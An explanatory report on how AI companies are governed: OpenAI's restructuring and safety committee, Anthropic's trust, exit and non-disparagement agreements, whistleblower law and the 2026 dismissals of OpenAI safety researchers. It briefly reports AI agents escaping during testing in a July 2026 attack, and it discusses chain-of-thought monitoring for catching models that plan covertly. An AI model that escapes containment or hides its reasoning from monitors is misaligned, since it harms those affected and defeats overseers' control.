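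Other shareholders can also remove a director. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on October 2025 shareholdings and one vote per share, investors acting against the Foundation would have needed about nine-tenths of the 74% it did not own. They would need a smaller fraction if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake.

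A more immediate weakness is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The attorneys general required only that a second Foundation director be off the company's board within a year. A director who serves on both boards has to supervise the company in one role and help run it in the other. The agreement addresses this with annual training on the separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

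The attorneys general also obtained ways to monitor OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and pay for any experts the state hires to examine the proposal. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it.

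Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still worse than the old structure. The cap on investors' profits is gone, and so is the promise that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, although Fortune (2025) reported that its access to confidential research methods will end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI recommitted to its Charter, including the promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first, but left that promise out of the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, experts told CalMatters that there were many ways the for-profit company could still end up in charge.

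### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation has its most direct power over OpenAI's models through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model's risks are within OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

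There appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a model's release until a danger had been dealt with. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

A veto can work without being used, because a company that expects a refusal may fix the problem first. But outsiders can't tell whether this is happening at OpenAI or whether its Safety and Security Committee approves everything. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed or stopped, which would not help an attacker.

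Not For Private Gain was also concerned that a September 2024 document defining the committee's powers is not public. It wanted the committee's members to have full-time staff and outside experts, because they work part-time and supervise a company with thousands of employees. It worried about a warrant from OpenAI that gives the Foundation additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's committee could therefore cost the Foundation money by delaying a lucrative model.

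The power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer test environments. But California's agreement does not mention stopping a test or a training run. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta, who made that agreement, based the state's lawsuit over the attack on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

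### Musk's attempt to undo the structure in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission as a private individual. In February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves by building a business on it. He wanted the court to send more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

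OpenAI answered that Musk's donations came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit. It also said that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company, had tried to control it, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to file, and they decided that he had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims.

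Musk correctly complained that the court never ruled on the merits, though the trial included evidence on them. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit far richer. Musk said he would appeal. For now, the attorneys general remain best placed to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose in court.

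### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which has no parent charity, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust owns a single Class T share, which entitles it to no profits but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic phased in this power as time passed and the company raised money.

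*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that by October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven seats on the board. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under Anthropic's rules the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so the trust would have a majority only once it filled its empty seat.

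Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies submit before a listing, on 26 October 2026. The trust will still elect a majority of the board, but the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use that block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. People who buy the ordinary shares will have the other 49.9% of the votes, however much of the company they own.

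The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes this as insulation from investors. The arrangement protects the company from a hostile takeover or impatient shareholders. It also protects management, because two of the founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

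The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they would have to work through the directors they elect. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again.

Whether the trust can survive a serious dispute with shareholders is harder to judge. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which bars anyone from converting the trust's special share without the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

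If he is right, the trust can restrain outside investors but not a united company. That would be a serious limit, because staff and founders defeated OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The public has no legal means of making the trustees act. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in 2023 that Anthropic itself could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held large enough stakes for long enough. Going public will at least make it easier to sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Before the listing, shareholders need to own 2% of Anthropic between them to sue, a stake that would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expects. After the listing, $2 million of stock between them would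 be enough.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get outside governance after selling the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never disclosed the members. The founders then negotiated for years for more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that their proposals included a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they believed no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused, and the talks ended that spring.

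By then DeepMind depended on its owner, Alphabet, which had covered years of losses and in 2019 had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders had good arguments but nothing to bargain with, since Google already owned the research and paid for the computers. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its trust into its charter while it was still raising money, when investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest.

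### Whether money defeats such boards

The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 is the best evidence that investors and employees with shares can defeat a board that acts within its rights. Their incentive to do so has since grown, because a board that dismisses a popular chief executive now puts far more of its employees' money at risk. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* puts Greg Brockman's stake at about $30 billion and the whole company at $852 billion, roughly ten times its 2023 valuation.

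Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem. They own no shares in the company, so money is less likely to sway them, but that would not persuade an engineer whose savings depend on the share price to support them.

Attorneys general, by contrast, keep their jobs and powers when a company's staff threaten to resign. In 2025 they made OpenAI keep a structure it had planned to abandon, while it needed investors' money. Charters also help. OpenAI's investors can't take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors without the Foundation's consent, even if staff resign en masse.

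But investors got much of what they wanted from the restructuring, including an end to the cap on their profits. The attorneys general also had the most leverage while OpenAI needed their approval. Now they have to find a breach and prove it, often with information the company supplies.

State attorneys general also have other interests to consider. OpenAI's first promise in its agreement with California is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite these interests. His office can't oversee Anthropic in the same way, because no charity controls that company.

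The legal protections work best against changes that need formal approval, such as a sale or a new mission. They are much weaker when a board has just removed the company's leader and needs hundreds of employees to stay. OpenAI's directors made it harder to keep staff in 2023 by giving them only one sentence about candour as an explanation, when the value of their shares was at stake. A board that acts over safety would have to explain on the first day what it knows, and much of that may be confidential.

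## Exit agreements and confidentiality terms that limit what insiders can say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week after the press exposed it.

### What departing employees had to sign

Piper (2024) first reported on OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May. The agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Piper contrasted this with Greg Brockman's statement to her in 2019 that the governance of AGI was something "we really want broad input on".

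OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) in stages. Employees generally think of vested equity as wages already paid. But in its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity.

Departing employees who signed OpenAI's release gave up nearly all legal claims against the company, including claims of retaliation. They also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise covered true statements as well as false ones and had no end date. They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser, and they were liable if one of those people revealed them.

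In return for these promises, departing OpenAI employees kept the equity they had already earned. Companies usually pay extra for such promises as part of a severance package. If OpenAI could prove a breach, it was entitled to recover the equity, damages and legal fees. Most disputes would go to private arbitration.

The release also became void unless the employee signed within seven days, although the letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

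When another employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent new papers that threatened instead to exclude him from future share sales unless he signed. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so staff can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. If excluded, he would still own his shares but might have no way to sell them.

OpenAI probably could not have enforced all of this. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and was head of research at METR by 2024, wrote that she later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. She had always assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But someone with a week to decide and most of their wealth at stake could hardly rely on that.

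### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the release so that he could criticise the company later. On LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that funders compensate Kokotajlo. In reply to another user, Kokotajlo estimated that he had given up about 85% of his family's net worth.

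His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million according to the NZ Herald, and about $2 million according to TIME. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, they had $2 million in total, and refusing would have left them with $300,000.

People who were already rich could most easily afford to refuse to sign. A colleague with the same equity as Kokotajlo but only $50,000 in savings would have lost 97% of their wealth by refusing. If both households spent $100,000 a year, Kokotajlo's could have lasted three years without an income and the colleague's six months. Someone with the same equity and $10 million in other assets would have lost less than 15%.

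Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity. On 23 May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. He had resigned in April, so his 60-day deadline had not yet passed. Christian, in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, pointed out an apparent contradiction between OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and Kokotajlo's belief that he had given his up. Both could be right if the deadline had not passed.

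### The apology and the release of former staff

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. She asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but claimed that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Days later, as Gizmodo reported, Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on this. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that holds staff equity. These gave OpenAI discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could take part in share sales. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that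 his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause. But his apology addressed only the cancellation of equity, not the threat to bar people from selling it. It remains unclear who authorised that threat.

On 23 May, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and began releasing former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees. It excluded anyone with a mutual agreement, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to the Vox reporter, Ilya Sutskever had such an agreement, and the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI probably did too. If so, OpenAI left some of its best-informed potential critics under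 the old restriction.

The wording of the release also varied. Some people received an email releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, while others learned only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that not intending to enforce the agreement was very different from revoking it. The contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties, so the legal force of an email was uncertain. In practice, though, OpenAI could hardly have sued a critic after publicly promising not to.

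In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information and to waive whistleblower awards. When a whistleblower's information leads to a successful large case, the SEC awards them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

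The exit release only partly supports the complaint. Two of its clauses expressly allowed people to give information to government agencies but had them waive money from the resulting proceedings. It is unclear whether the waiver included an award from the SEC or only payments from OpenAI. The complaint also covered other agreements, including employment contracts.

### Asking former staff to say they are free

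Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was satisfied or had been barred from criticising it. In late May 2024, members of LessWrong proposed a way to find out, based on the "warrant canary", a statement some companies publish saying that they have never received a secret government order for customers' data. If an order arrives, the company can remove the statement without mentioning the order.

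The LessWrong version was a request for former OpenAI staff to state publicly that they were not under a non-disparagement agreement. The more people did so, the more likely it would be that those who stayed silent were under one. Suppose 100 people have left a company and 20 of them are still forbidden to criticise it. If 90% of the other 80 speak up, only 8 unrestricted people stay silent alongside the 20, and a silent person has a 71% chance of being restricted. If only 10% speak up, 72 unrestricted people stay silent and the chance falls to 22%, barely above the 20% one would assume if nobody had made a statement.

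The organisers estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, but when they counted, only five had publicly reported being released from it.

The canaries did settle some individual cases. The organisers were most worried about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, because a hidden promise not to criticise OpenAI could distort their judgement. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and two others on the list replied that they had never signed such a promise. Barnes replied that OpenAI had recently released her from hers.

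People also had reasons to stay silent after their release. One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and felt unable to say anything until OpenAI gave permission. Others may have wanted to look neutral in a policy job, or not bothered to speak. The Vox reporter had been in contact with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Their accounts suggest that the release was widespread, and they are better evidence than the low number of canaries, which suggests the opposite.

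### Anthropic's own non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024, after a user raised the matter. He wrote that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had started removing them in June and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

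McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could reveal the agreements' existence. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, replied that his had clearly forbidden him to do so.

Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's because people who refused to sign a severance agreement lost only an extra payment. But the secrecy Nanda described would have misled outsiders in the same way, and Anthropic began correcting its terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

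### What still keeps insiders quiet

Confidentiality is the first of the remaining restrictions. Kokotajlo avoided new obligations when he left OpenAI, but remained under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Barnes thought such agreements restrained safety criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did. Anything employees learned only through their work was already confidential, so the non-disparagement clause mainly affected criticism based on public information. For example, a former employee can write that a company releases models too fast, but probably not that its testers asked for four weeks and were given one.

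Exit agreements can define confidential information very broadly. In OpenAI's 2024 release agreement, the definition included trade secrets and computer programs, but also policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". A cautious person could conclude that almost nothing about the company was safe to discuss.

OpenAI also still controls when its staff can sell shares. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that in 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. Including former staff fits the company's 2024 assurance that it expected them to remain eligible, but they have to wait for it to arrange a sale. Fortune (2026) spoke to a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a start-up and was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity, a huge part of his net worth. He did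 not mention pressure to keep quiet, but people in his position have an obvious reason not to annoy the company.

A company can offer departing employees their unvested equity in exchange for silence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he was about to receive his first equity, worth close to $1 million. He says OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

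Jacob Coxon gave up his first equity at Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and needed to stay for six to receive it. In a post on X, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

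The sacrifice makes it easier to believe that Coxon is sincere, but it doesn't show that his claims are correct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to do so in future. His case shows that an Anthropic researcher could leave and criticise the industry publicly, but it is weak evidence of what happens when someone wants to reveal a particular failure.

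Career concerns can discourage even people with no shares left from speaking out. Barnes said a company could act against a critic without going to court, for example by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their friends who still work there. She added that many researchers prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

### The case for confidentiality

Some of these restrictions have a reasonable defence, which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave in June 2024 in response to the "Right to Warn" letter. In that letter, current and former AI company staff asked for protection when they raised concerns about risk. Achiam supported public discussion of the dangers, but objected that the proposals would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which he said could be "outright dangerous". He argued that AI researchers had always been free to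 talk about catastrophic risks because their employers trusted them to keep secrets, and that companies might share less with their safety teams if that trust broke down.

This is a good argument for keeping technical secrets, but it does not justify a ban on criticism. Achiam himself thought a narrower request, limited to discussing risk without revealing confidential material, would have been enough. The argument also does not explain why staffing levels and internal policies should all be secret.

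Barnes favoured clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when they have to disclose confidential information to do so. She also liked a proposal under which a company would underline certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach corrections visible to readers. For example, if a company had promised to pause development at some level of capability until a safeguard was ready, a researcher could add that nobody was working on the safeguard. Outsiders would learn that the promise was in doubt without learning how the model works. They would still have trouble telling honest corrections from malicious ones, and in a small team the company might easily guess who had written a correction.

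## Raising concerns from inside: reporting channels, legal protection and dismissals

An employee whose contract allows criticism still has to decide whom to tell about a particular danger. US law mostly protects people who tell a manager or a government official, and rarely those who tell a journalist or an outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 after investigating their contact with an outside researcher. The company and the researchers still disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

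### Where a warning can go

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in California discovers that nobody is monitoring the AI agents in a hacking test. The researcher could report the problem to any of these recipients.

| Recipient | Who learns the researcher's name | Who has to answer | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager and anyone the manager tells | Nobody, unless company policy requires it | For reports of lawbreaking and, for some safety staff, of catastrophic danger |
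| Anonymous hotline | Nobody, unless the details give it away | The company, through monthly updates | The same |
| Board committee | The directors, if the researcher signs | Nobody by law | Probably the same |
| Regulator | Officials, who normally keep it confidential | Nobody, since officials choose which cases to pursue | The same |
| Journalist or outside safety group | The recipient, and the company if it traces the contact | Nobody | Usually none |

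A manager can fix a reported problem fastest but often has a deadline to meet. Months before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Members of Congress described this exchange in a letter to Altman, citing the *New York Times*, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

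A hotline lets staff report a concern without going through their manager. Under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, the largest developers must run an anonymous channel for staff who work on serious safety risks. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Executives can therefore no longer keep a warning made through this channel from the board. But anonymity is hard to protect in a small team, because if only six people knew that a test was running unmonitored, an investigator can assume that one of them reported it.

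Directors can overrule management, but staff have not always had a safe way to reach them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that the inquiry into Altman's 2023 removal gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Employees who still worked for Altman would have risked him finding out what they had said.

A regulator can demand documents and take a company to court, but an employee's request does not oblige it to do either. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of the reports his office receives. A journalist can make a warning public within days and will usually protect the source's name. The employer can still search for the source among its staff, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

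### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Congress wrote much of US whistleblower law after financial scandals. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. These laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. They may not protect an engineer who thinks a company is releasing a model too early, or building one whose reasoning nobody can read, because those actions may be legal.

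*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains how little the remaining law helps. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most states, though not New York, protect private employees only if they report a violation of the law.

Google DeepMind's London staff have stronger protection in this respect. British law protects workers who report a reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, as long as the disclosure is in the public interest. Workers who go to the press must meet much stricter conditions.

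Employees also have to prove why they lost their jobs. The disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed OpenAI's "adult mode", is better evidence of how hard retaliation is to establish than of the pattern of silencing that Sayidali and colleagues describe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished her for objecting or dismissed her for unrelated misconduct around the same time. Colleagues who saw it happen can't tell either, and they may keep quiet to be safe.

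### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. All the signatories who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to:

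- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never use vested equity to punish it
- create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

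OpenAI and Anthropic largely met the demand to allow criticism when they began dropping their non-disparagement terms in mid-2024. Anthropic also promised in its October 2024 safety framework not to use such terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

The anonymous channel exists only in part. SB 53 requires an internal channel, and directors see the reports, but it serves only current employees and does not connect them to outside experts. Anonymity is also hard to verify when the company runs the hotline.

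None of the large developers appears to have accepted the demand about publishing confidential information. Joshua Achiam objected to leaving such disclosures to each employee's judgement, but a company could partly address his objection by setting a deadline. For example, staff could take a warning to a named outside body if the board did not answer within 30 days.

The companies' published policies differ mostly in how much they reveal. OpenAI put its full policy on raising concerns online in October 2024, but only after the press had exposed its exit agreements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy.

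Anthropic's October 2024 framework described a narrower channel, through which staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the executive in charge of it. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. But an employee who thought the framework itself was too weak would have had no breach to report.

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and direct staff to helplines. Such codes mainly cover issues like fraud, harassment and conflicts of interest. xAI wrote in its 2025 risk framework that employees could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but did not explain there how it would handle internal reports.

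### What the law protects now

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

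This threshold is very high. An employee who had correctly predicted the Hugging Face attack in June, down to the datasets and credentials affected, would have fallen far short of it. To qualify, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear something much worse, or evidence that OpenAI was breaking SB 53. California's general whistleblower law might have helped if the employee reasonably believed that the test would break another law, such as the one against hacking.

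SB 53's rules of proof are more favorable to employees. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague reference to lost trust would probably not meet that standard.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Republican Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would lower the threshold by protecting private employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have relied on this wording for decades, and that courts have not made people wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress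 Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that it would cover former employees and independent contractors and allow six years to file a claim, but would not pay rewards.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies but still divided over which committees should do so.

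The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. An employee who reports a failure to do so is therefore reporting a violation of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has an online tool for anonymous reports.

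The directive also gives EU workers something close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. Workers who go public keep their protection if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent. But most of OpenAI's researchers work in the United States, and they would probably struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal there.

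### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

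Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on "chain-of-thought" monitoring, which Wang co-authored. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Developers could lose this ability if they build models that do more of their reasoning internally. The three researchers had raised this concern inside OpenAI during 2026.

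The fullest account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these opaque designs. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

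On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It had other reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company dismissed the researchers weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions there.

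Investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the three had set these messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers into separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

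The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, OpenAI told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property.

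Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

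On 8 October, the researchers published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied being The Information's source and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi.

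OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly, although the letter had gone to the people who are supposed to supervise them. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors but stood by the dismissals. They said that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not more specific.

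### What nobody has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or how. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to *The Information*. The subject of the investigation is also uncertain. The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models, while Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

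Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect people if somebody steals a phone. But because the messages had disappeared, OpenAI couldn't check what its staff had sent, and the researchers couldn't use them to clear themselves. The company said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

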